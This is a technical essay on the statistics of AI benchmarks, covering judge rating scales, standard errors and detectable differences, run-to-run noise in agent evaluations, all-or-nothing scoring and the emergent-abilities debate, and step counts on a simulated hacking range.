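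A finer scale helps only if the judge can use it consistently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked six language models and twelve graduate students to rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items were drawn equally from six benchmarks, on topics such as toxic language, moral choices and summary quality. The researchers then compared each item's average human and AI ratings.

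Their main measure was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between items:

ICC = items / (items + raters + remaining error),

where each term is a variance. It equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, and it falls if one group is consistently more generous than the other.

| Scale | Human–AI agreement (ICC) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
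|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tested the range of numbers rather than the coarseness of the grid, and it isn't good evidence for coarse scales. The middle scale also did worst, which a simple effect of coarseness wouldn't explain. With 150 items, the standard error of an agreement figure near 0.85 is roughly 0.02, so the small lead of 0–5 over 0–100 may be chance. For GPT-4o, the judge that agreed best with humans, the two scales gave agreement figures of 0.816 and 0.810.

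The choice of scale mattered more for some tasks than for others. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues checked whether each AI judge gave equivalent ratings when only the scale changed. Average agreement across the three scales was 0.958 for moral choices but 0.740 for open-ended conversation. For Mistral-7B, a small model, agreement on the conversations was only 0.479. An evaluator who switches from a 10-point to a 5-point scale between two releases may therefore mistake a change in the judge's behaviour for a change in the model. The judges in this study are well behind the best models of late 2026, so newer ones may be more consistent.

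### When a coarse display is better

The best argument for coarse display is that extra digits can mislead readers, a problem known as false precision. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a score of 64.9 for Claude Fable 5. If repeating the tests could move the score by almost a point, the last digit meant very little, but readers might still have taken a lead of 0.2 seriously. Rounding the score to 65 avoids that risk.

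Rounding can also mislead readers, who may take a one-point gap seriously when the exact gap is 0.2. Two models that far apart will show different whole numbers about one time in five. Rounding therefore removes many tiny false differences but exaggerates a few. A stated margin of error deals with false differences more directly. The research group Epoch AI gives lower and upper confidence limits beside each score in the data table for its composite index, so readers can see whether two models' ranges overlap.

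Coarse ratings can also look more repeatable while being less precise. Suppose an AI judge's unrounded score for the same answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Two ratings of that answer will match about 77% of the time if the judge rates in whole numbers, but only about 14% of the time if it rates in tenths of a point. However, when the whole-number ratings differ, they differ by a full point, so their typical disagreement (the square root of the average squared difference) is 0.48 points, compared with 0.28 for unrounded scores.

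Whole-number scores might still make a judge more consistent in another way, since a clear description of each level could help it apply the same standard every time. The evidence on this is mixed. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who rated machine-written language agreed more on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. An evaluator could test this for a particular judge by having it rate the same answers twice on each scale and comparing the size of the disagreements, as well as the number of exact matches.

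Evaluators who already have the unrounded figure can answer most objections to rounding by publishing it beside the coarse one. The Future of Life Institute prints 2.28 next to OpenAI's C, so a casual reader can use the letter and a researcher can follow the score from one edition to the next. The finer figure should come with a margin of error so that it doesn't look more precise than it is. If an AI judge was asked only for a whole number or a pass-or-fail verdict, there is no unrounded score to publish, but the evaluator can release the ratings of individual answers or ask the judge to rate them again on a finer scale.

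## How item counts and random variation limit a score

Publishing an unrounded score removes the rounding error, but chance still affects the score. On a short test, the possible scores are far apart and the random error is large. The random error is nearly always larger than the gap between possible scores.

Suppose a test has n items, a model attempts each of them once, and its average success probability is p. One more pass raises the score by 1/n, so 1/n is the grid width. If the items are a random sample from a large pool, each mark is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent marks has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error:

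SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Dividing it by the grid width gives

SE ÷ (1/n) = √(np(1 − p)).

When p is close to 1, np(1 − p) is close to the expected number of failures, n(1 − p), and when p is close to 0, it is close to the expected number of successes, np. Random error therefore exceeds the grid width unless the model is likely to get only about one item wrong, or only about one right, in the whole test.

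With 30 items and a success probability of 90%, possible scores are 3.3 points apart and the standard error is 5.5 points. With 500 items and a success probability of 80%, possible scores are 0.2 points apart and the standard error is 1.8 points. Most of this finer spacing is useless for a single score, because the standard error is nine times the spacing.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

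To compare two models, a developer needs the standard error of the difference between their scores. If each model attempts its own set of 500 items and succeeds about 80% of the time, each score has a standard error of 1.79 points. The two variances add, so the standard error of the difference is √2 × 1.79, or 2.53 points. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. Here, the difference must be at least 1.96 × 2.53, or about 5 points.

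A true difference of 5 points would reach significance only half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the observed difference as to enlarge it. For an 80% chance of reaching significance (80% power), the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The minimum detectable effect is then (1.96 + 0.84) × 2.53, or about 7 points.

| Items per model | Success probability | Grid width (points) | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
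|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 90% | 3.3 | 5.5 | 22 |
| 66 | 70% | 1.5 | 5.6 | 22 |
| 500 | 80% | 0.2 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 0.02 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

Halving the minimum detectable effect takes four times as many items. To detect a 1-point difference between models that score around 80%, the developer would need about 25,000 items for each model.

The 30-item test can't reliably detect any improvement in a model that starts at 90%. Such a model can gain at most 10 points, by going from 27 correct answers to 30, and even that gain is not statistically significant. If two equally good models make three mistakes between them, one of them will make all three about 24% of the time.

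Weak tests also exaggerate the differences that reach significance. Suppose one model is truly 1 point better than another, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 500 items. The difference will be significant only about 7% of the time, and whenever it is, the observed gap will be at least 5 points. In about one in seven of those cases, the worse model will score higher.

Some current benchmarks are short. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI, a company that contributes to it. In Snorkel AI's ranking for version 4.1, Copilot Fusion leads with 71.2%, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tie for second at 65.8%. If version 4.1 has about as many tasks, the 5.4-point gap is no larger than the standard error of one model's score from a single run. Repeated attempts and a task-by-task comparison could make the lead more convincing than it is from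 the ranking alone.

### Error bars for short tests

Much of the current advice on these calculations comes from Miller (2024), who recommends that evaluators report the standard error and the number of questions with every score, and calculate a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the score. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true score. The method relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve.

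Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how well confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem work on short tests. They simulated test results from known success probabilities and counted how often the intervals contained the true value. With 100 items, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The method also fails at the ends of the scale, since a perfect score gives a standard error of zero.

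Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true score. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the usual interval runs from 79% to an impossible 101%, while the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. For 400 out of 500, the two intervals differ by only about 0.2 points at each end. The Wilson interval therefore matters mostly for short tests and extreme scores, but it is easy enough to calculate that evaluators might as well always use it.

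### Variation between items and between attempts

Two models could both average 80% on the same 500 tasks, one by always solving the same 400 and failing the other 100, and the other by having a 0.8 probability of success on every task. The formula gives both a standard error of 1.8 points, but for different reasons. The first model scores exactly 80% on every run, and the uncertainty is about how it would do on other tasks. The second model's score changes from run to run, but its average would be the same on new tasks of the same kind.

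Most models are somewhere in between. If x is the success probability on an item, the variance of a single mark splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)],

where E means the average over all items. Var(x) measures how much success probabilities differ between items, and E[x(1 − x)] measures the variation between attempts at the same item. If the model makes K attempts at each item and the evaluator averages them, the attempt variation is divided by K and the item variation stays the same.

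In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the item variation is 1/12 and the attempt variation is 1/6. Making two attempts per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. For questions with one-word answers, an evaluator may be able to read the probability of the correct word directly from the model, which removes the attempt variation without repeated attempts.

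Adding new items reduces both the variation from the choice of items and the random variation between runs, so it is better than repeating the same items if both take the same effort. Repeats are most useful when the evaluator has no more items.

New items help less if they resemble the old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small model solve school mathematics problems made from templates, which vary the names and numbers but keep the same underlying question. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10. The usual 95% intervals were about as wide with 10 templates as with 100, so with 10 they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

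Statisticians adjust for correlation between items from the same source with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items from each source and ρ is the correlation between them. Qiu's pilot estimate of ρ was 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7 for ten problems per template. The 100 problems therefore gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Software tasks from the same project were much less correlated. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole set.

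### Testing both models on the same items

If two models attempt the same items, an unusually hard set will lower both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of that shared effect. A paired comparison uses this by calculating the difference on each item and then averaging the differences.

When two models attempt each item once, pass or fail, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores. Versions A and C from the first example solved 403 and 409 of the same 500 tasks. Suppose C solved 43 tasks that A failed, and A solved 37 that C failed. The standard error of the difference is then close to √(43 + 37)/500, or 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 points if each version had been tested on a separate set of 500 tasks. The gain of 1.2 points is smaller than either standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

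In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that, with one attempt per item, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to the standard error of a single model's score. By this rule, we would expect about 80 disagreements on 500 tasks, and pairing lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 7 points to 5.

Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between items but leaves the variation between attempts. Wang illustrates this with two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The last column below converts Wang's standard errors to 80% power.

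| Method | Difference needed for significance (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate items, one attempt | 11 | 15 |
| Separate items, many attempts | 8 | 11 |
| Same items, one attempt | 8 | 11 |
| Same items, many attempts | 2–4 | 3–6 |

Miller gives a general formula for planning such tests. With K attempts by each model at each of n items, and 80% power,

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K)/n).

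Here ω² is the variance across items of the difference between the two models' success probabilities, and σ²_A and σ²_B are the models' attempt variation. Miller gives an example with 198 items, where both models' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Miller calculates that increasing the number of attempts per item from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

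That calculation uses 1/9 for ω², but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which changes the two figures to 12.9 and 6.8. The same error affects Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. Under the stated assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 730 questions, not 969. With 198 items and ω² at 1/12, even unlimited attempts at each item would leave a minimum detectable effect of 5.7 points.

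### Repeated runs of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Small differences early in a run can change the rest of it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

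The standard deviations are a better guide than the gaps between the best and worst runs, because those gaps grow as researchers add runs. With ten runs, the gap is typically about three standard deviations.

Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. For one combination, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, and for another, the average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then chose "search" in one run and "check" in the other. In one of these runs, it then searched a single file and put its correction in the wrong place, while in the other it searched more widely and solved the task.

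Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference and 36 runs for a 1-point difference. These run counts apply only to the same 500 tasks, since the experiment did not vary the tasks. A claim about software work in general must also allow for variation from the choice of tasks. For example, one agent averaged 34.4% with a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the formula for a single run gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Run-to-run variation was therefore about half of the total variance for that agent. It was about a quarter for another agent, which averaged 63.5%.

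Wang finds that Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals also omit item variation and cover only attempt variation. With fewer than 100 tasks, item variation can be large.

An agent's overall score can stay nearly the same between runs even when its results on individual tasks change a lot. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent, also called SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of SWE-bench. The score had a standard deviation of 0.49 points, and the paper describes the variance as relatively low. But the agent solved 17.94% of tasks in one attempt on average, and 23.89% in at least one of two attempts.

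Those two figures are enough to estimate the attempt variation. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 1 − (1 − x)², which exceeds x by x(1 − x). The average attempt variation was therefore 0.2389 − 0.1794, or 0.0595. Dividing by 300 and taking the square root gives an expected standard deviation of 1.4 points, nearly three times the reported one. The six scores were probably closer together than usual by luck. Wang recommends estimating run-to-run variation from item-level results for this reason. In one simulated case with five runs, the item-level estimate had about 1/500 the variance of an estimate based only on the five total scores.

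### Computing resources

Agents also need a computer to work on, and its settings can change their scores. In February 2026, Anthropic published *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026), which describes how its staff ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory, while the loosest set no limit.

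The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strictest one. Some failures were technical faults such as crashes, which affected 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit, 2.1% when the limit was three times as high, and 0.5% with no limit. But most of the gain, nearly 4 points, came after the limit had tripled. With more memory, agents could install large software packages and run demanding tests, which gave them new ways to solve tasks. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, across 227 tasks with ten attempts each.

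Repeating a test on the same computer doesn't average out this kind of difference, because every run has the same limit. Segato advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched their settings. Terminal-Bench has since used the experiment's method to choose limits for version 4.0.

Other parts of the set-up also affect scores. Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reported the largest gains on tasks where earlier failures came from problems such as unsuitable resource limits or faulty instructions. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models with three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, but 8 points is only four tasks, so chance may explain much of the difference.

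Technical problems can change the number of items. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model scored 70% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Variation during training

Developers often train small models on competing datasets, then train a large model on the best dataset. This works only if the benchmark ranks the small models in the same order as the large ones. But scores fluctuate even within a single training run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that one model's scores on a set of science questions spanned 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

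"Signal and Noise: A Framework for Reducing Uncertainty in Language Model Evaluation" compared 30 benchmarks by their ratio of signal to noise. Signal was the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise was the standard deviation of a model's scores across its final checkpoints, both divided by the average score. To test whether this ratio was useful, the researchers took existing models of several sizes, each trained on one of 25 datasets, and counted how often the small models correctly predicted which of two datasets produced the better large model. The ratio explained about 63% of the variation in this success rate between benchmarks, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

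Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints raised the success rate for the 30-benchmark average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Shortening a test can also help. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 16 subjects with high ratios predicted the better dataset more often than the full set did, by 2.6 points. Choosing the subjects and judging the choice on the same models may exaggerate the gain, but removing badly written questions plausibly helps more than adding similar ones. Heineman and colleagues' noise measure leaves out item variation, since every checkpoint answers the same questions.

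### When a test finds no significant difference

A non-significant result does not show that nothing has changed, although developers sometimes conclude that it does. In Segato's experiment, the full gain was 6 points and nearly 4 of them came later, so tripling the memory limit must have raised the observed score by about 2 points. This change was not significant. Its p-value was 0.40, which means that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large 40% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of nearly 7.

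A developer who wants to show that two versions perform about equally well needs an equivalence test. Before running it, the developer chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The test must rule out both a loss and a gain as large as the margin, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus the margin.

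In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, a model called Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% at its normal temperature and 63.8% at temperature zero, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points over ten runs each. The standard error of the difference is √(1.1²/10 + 1.6²/10), or 0.61 points, and the 90% interval for the difference is −0.8 to +1.4 points. On these 500 tasks, the two settings are therefore equivalent within a margin of 2 points, but the data can't establish equivalence within 1 point.

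Single runs on separate sets of 500 items could not establish even the wider margin. If both models scored exactly 80%, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores would be about 4 points either way. The developer would need about 6,800 items per model to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 points, even if the models were truly identical.

For safety, a developer may only need to rule out a decline, which requires a one-sided test called a non-inferiority test. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests and the developer wants to show that the next version's rate is not lower by half a percentage point or more. If the two versions are equally safe, the developer needs about 9,700 separate requests per version for an 80% chance of showing this. If the developer found no significant difference in a few hundred requests, the new version could still be carrying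 out twice as many dangerous requests as the old one.

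## Pass-or-fail scoring of tasks with many steps

More items and more attempts give a better estimate of a model's success rate, but they are much less helpful for detecting improvement when that rate barely changes as the model improves. This happens on long tasks that give credit only if the model completes every step. A model can halve its error rate and still fail such a task almost every time.

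### From single steps to whole tasks

Suppose a task has n steps, the model completes each one with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, meaning that the result of one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another, the probability of completing the whole task is pⁿ. For a task of 50 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 | Average steps completed before a mistake |
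|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 |
| 95% | 8% | 18 |
| 99% | 61% | 39 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |

In a task with 50 steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 91% adds only 0.4 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 24 points. Pass-or-fail scores would therefore barely change for a long time and then rise suddenly, even if the reliability of each step rose at a constant rate. If an evaluator gave ten attempts each to a version with 90% reliability per step and a version with 95%, there would be about a 43% chance that neither passed once. The average number of steps completed before the first failure would reveal the improvement much earlier, since it nearly doubles between those two versions.

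The steps in real tasks are rarely independent. Suppose a model reads the situation correctly in half of its runs and then completes each step with 99% probability, but misreads it in the other half and completes each step with only 81% probability. Its average reliability per step is still 90%, but it completes the 50-step task about 30% of the time, compared with 0.5% if every step had an independent 90% chance of success. Mistakes concentrated in some runs lower the completion rate less than the same number spread across all runs, because further mistakes in a failed run don't change its score.

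Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99.9% of the time at each of 49 steps but only 10% of the time at one other, it completes the task in about 9.5% of runs. Doubling its success rate at the hard step doubles its completion rate, so the completion rate rises as gradually as the success rate at that step.

The largest departure from the simple calculation is that a capable agent notices and fixes some of its mistakes. If it fixes a share r of them, the reliability of each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 90%, fixing half of the mistakes raises reliability to 95%, and fixing nine-tenths raises it to 99%. Going from fixing none to fixing nine-tenths would raise the chance of completing a 50-step task from 0.5% to 61%, even though the model makes just as many mistakes.

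Evaluators influence how much a model can recover from mistakes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt at a task. Repeated submission improved results on all five benchmarks in their main experiment, which covered software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. In one version of the experiment, models also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Somebody breaking into a computer gets that kind of feedback automatically, while somebody drafting a contract usually doesn't, so the right test conditions depend on the use the evaluator has in mind.

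### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022 that large language models have "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from those smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) calls this the most widely used definition in the academic literature. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing until the models reach a certain size and then rises steeply. The idea worried safety researchers because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

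Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. They explain the jumps by applying the many-step calculation to tokens. As models grow, the probability p of getting a token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when every token is right, the score is roughly pᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls much more evenly. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 raises the share of perfect answers from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the number of wrong tokens falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. The formula pᴸ treats tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't really true, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

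The researchers then tested the explanation on four models of the GPT-3 family, which range from 350 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a perfect answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits jumped as the models got larger. When the researchers scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly. With enough test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure, so some of the earlier zeros had come from tests too short to register rare successes.

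Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Emergent abilities appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics, and two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. They argue that the 92% figure doesn't just reflect how often those two metrics were used, because many tasks had several metrics and the others usually showed no jump.

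A direct comparison is more convincing. The researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA models showed a jump and rescored them with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer. The jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric. A steep curve on a pass-or-fail score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

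### PassUntil

A gentler metric doesn't tell a developer when a model will start to produce complete answers, which is often what the developer wants to know. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, made this objection and kept the pass-or-fail score, but measured it far more finely. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

1. The model answers an item, choosing its words at random.
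2. A program checks the answer immediately.
3. The model keeps trying until r answers have passed. Hu and colleagues set r as low as 1 or 2 to save effort.
4. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success probability is r/K.

For example, if r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 0.005%. An ordinary test with one attempt at the item would almost certainly have recorded a fail. To avoid endless attempts, Hu and colleagues stopped at a limit such as 100,000. This limit makes very small probabilities hard to measure, since a model with a success probability of 1 in 100,000 would have a 37% chance of failing every one of 100,000 attempts.

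The estimate r/K also tends to be too high, because a lucky early success raises it by more than an unlucky delay lowers it. If the true probability is 1%, the average estimate is about 4.7% when r is 1 and 1.9% when r is 2. Averaging over many items doesn't remove this bias. An evaluator who needs the probability itself as well as its trend could use (r − 1)/(K − 1), which is correct on average when r is at least 2.

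Hu and colleagues used these estimates to predict the performance of a larger model. If the success probability of a model with N parameters is exp(−cN^(−α)), with c and α positive constants, then plotting log(−log(success probability)) against log N gives a straight line. If each tenfold increase in size halves cN^(−α) and the smallest model has a success probability of 0.01%, the next four models have success probabilities of 1%, 10%, 32% and 56%. On a test with one attempt at each of 50 items, the first model would probably have no successes and the second perhaps one, so the rise in scores after that would look like a breakthrough.

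The researchers trained two series of models on different data, with sizes from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of the largest. Besides HumanEval's programming problems, they used Date Understanding, which tests reasoning about dates, and Emoji Movie, in which the model must name the film that a string of emojis represents.

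| Task | Series | Measured | Predicted | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1 | 5.990% | 5.987% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 4.279% | 4.402% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 2 | 0.346% | 0.352% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 2 | 0.261% | 0.311% | +19% |

The 0.05% error that Hu and colleagues report in their abstract is the best of four results. Their largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method predicts over a large increase in scale. It does show that small models were improving steadily at tasks where an ordinary test would have scored them almost zero.

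Some abilities grew faster than the law predicts. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that ask a model to follow an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, improvement sped up as models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so the researchers lacked some of the data points they needed to classify the curves.

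Having many steps can't explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues proved that if each step follows the law at its own rate, the whole task improves more slowly than the law predicts, because the easy steps soon have little room to improve and the hardest step limits further progress. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task and that a better one takes over as the model grows, though they describe their test of this idea as superficial. If they are right, a forecast from small models could be much too low even if it is smooth and precise.

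PassUntil suits short answers that a program can check. It doesn't work well on multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among four options passes 25% of the time and hides small differences in skill. It is also impractical for long tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that one attempt at a long hacking test costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 100,000 attempts would cost about $8.5 million.

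### Jumps on continuous measures

Some transitions remain when researchers switch to a continuous measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, for models tested at many points during training. The researchers measured accuracy, the Brier score and the probability the model assigned to the correct option. All three began to improve only after the model's loss, its average error in predicting its training text, fell below a certain level.

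This result challenges Schaeffer and colleagues' assumption that the probability of a correct token rises smoothly, but not their arithmetic. It doesn't settle whether anything changed suddenly inside the models. Even a one-letter answer may require a model to understand the question, recall a fact and match the fact to a letter. If the model needs all three abilities and each improves gradually, the probability of the correct letter could still rise steeply.

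*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) studies a model with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespearean text one character at a time. At one point in training, several statistics shifted abruptly together, including average word length and the number of correctly spelled words, although the loss curve showed no such shift. Hong and Hong treat this as evidence of a real reorganisation. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so their word counts are partly open to the same objection as exact-match scores.

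A smooth average can also hide sudden jumps in individual models. Berti and colleagues' survey includes evidence that repeatedly training the same model from different random starting points can produce two distinct groups, one with an ability and one without it. As models get larger, more runs end up in the group with the ability, so the average rises gradually even if no individual model has half of the ability. Berti and colleagues prefer to look for a mechanism inside the network that explains an ability, and they note that researchers have not yet done this for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

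The other main reply is that people may need a score to show whether a model finishes the task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is partly about how a metric relates to actual mastery of a task, as well as about its mathematical form. A payroll program that handles nine of its ten steps correctly may be useless to the company that ordered it. Suppose that one model gets 90% of the steps right in every run, while another gets all of them right in half of its runs and 70% in the rest. The first averages 90% and the second 85%, but only the second ever finishes the task. Anyone who needs finished work should prefer the second model, even though it scores lower with partial credit.

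A completed-task score is the right measure of whether a model is useful today, but partial credit better shows how close it is to becoming useful.

### When related metrics disagree about a gap

The choice of metric can also determine whether one model seems to be catching up with another. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models, whose developers spend more and more on computing power, with models that a developer trains on a fixed budget. Both improve, because chips and methods get better for everyone, but the leading models improve faster, which raises the question of whether the gap will close.

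Fogelson and colleagues proved that it always closes eventually on any metric that has an upper limit and never falls as computing power grows. Both models approach the same ceiling, and the slower one gets there later. On a metric without a ceiling, the gap usually persists or grows. (The exception is a metric that rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power.)

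This distinction can separate two metrics of the same ability. Suppose a cheap model now fails at 10% of steps and a leading model at 1%, and a few years later those rates have fallen to 1% and 0.01%.

| Measure | Gap now | Gap later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one step | 9 points (90% and 99%) | 1 point (99% and 99.99%) |
| Ratio of failure rates | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Success on a task of 1,000 independent steps | almost none (both near 0%) | 90 points (near 0% and 90%) |

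A customer who asks for short pieces of work and checks each one will soon find the two models interchangeable, but one who wants to hand over a thousand-step project will find the leading model far better. Fogelson and colleagues give a similar example of two software engineers. One wants higher accuracy on tasks of a fixed length, and the other wants a model that can do longer tasks within a tolerable error rate. The length of the longest such task is roughly what researchers call a time horizon.

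The gap on the thousand-step task will also close eventually, since success there can't exceed 100% either. The theorem doesn't establish when, and policymakers may have to deal with decades of widening first. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much computing power for training, so a cheap model might need a long time to catch up.

The same problem affects measures of safety. Suppose that each year a developer halves the share of tests in which its model misbehaves, but the harm from each incident triples because the model is more capable. The benchmark would show steady progress while the expected harm rose by half each year. Fogelson and colleagues' general advice to work out which quantity matters before drawing conclusions from a gap seems right, though people with different aims will often choose different quantities.

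### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute has published both how often models finish a hacking task and how many of its steps they complete. The task takes place on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which the model starts with access to part of the system. It requires 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

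The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the first complete success in April. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, had never finished it but averaged 16 steps.

A reader who saw only completions would have seen no sign of progress before April. One way to judge whether the average of 16 steps gave any warning is to assume that every step is equally reliable and that the first mistake ends the run, and then calculate how many completions each average implies.

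| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Completions the average implies | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | about 2 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 4 or 5 in 10 | 3 in 10 |

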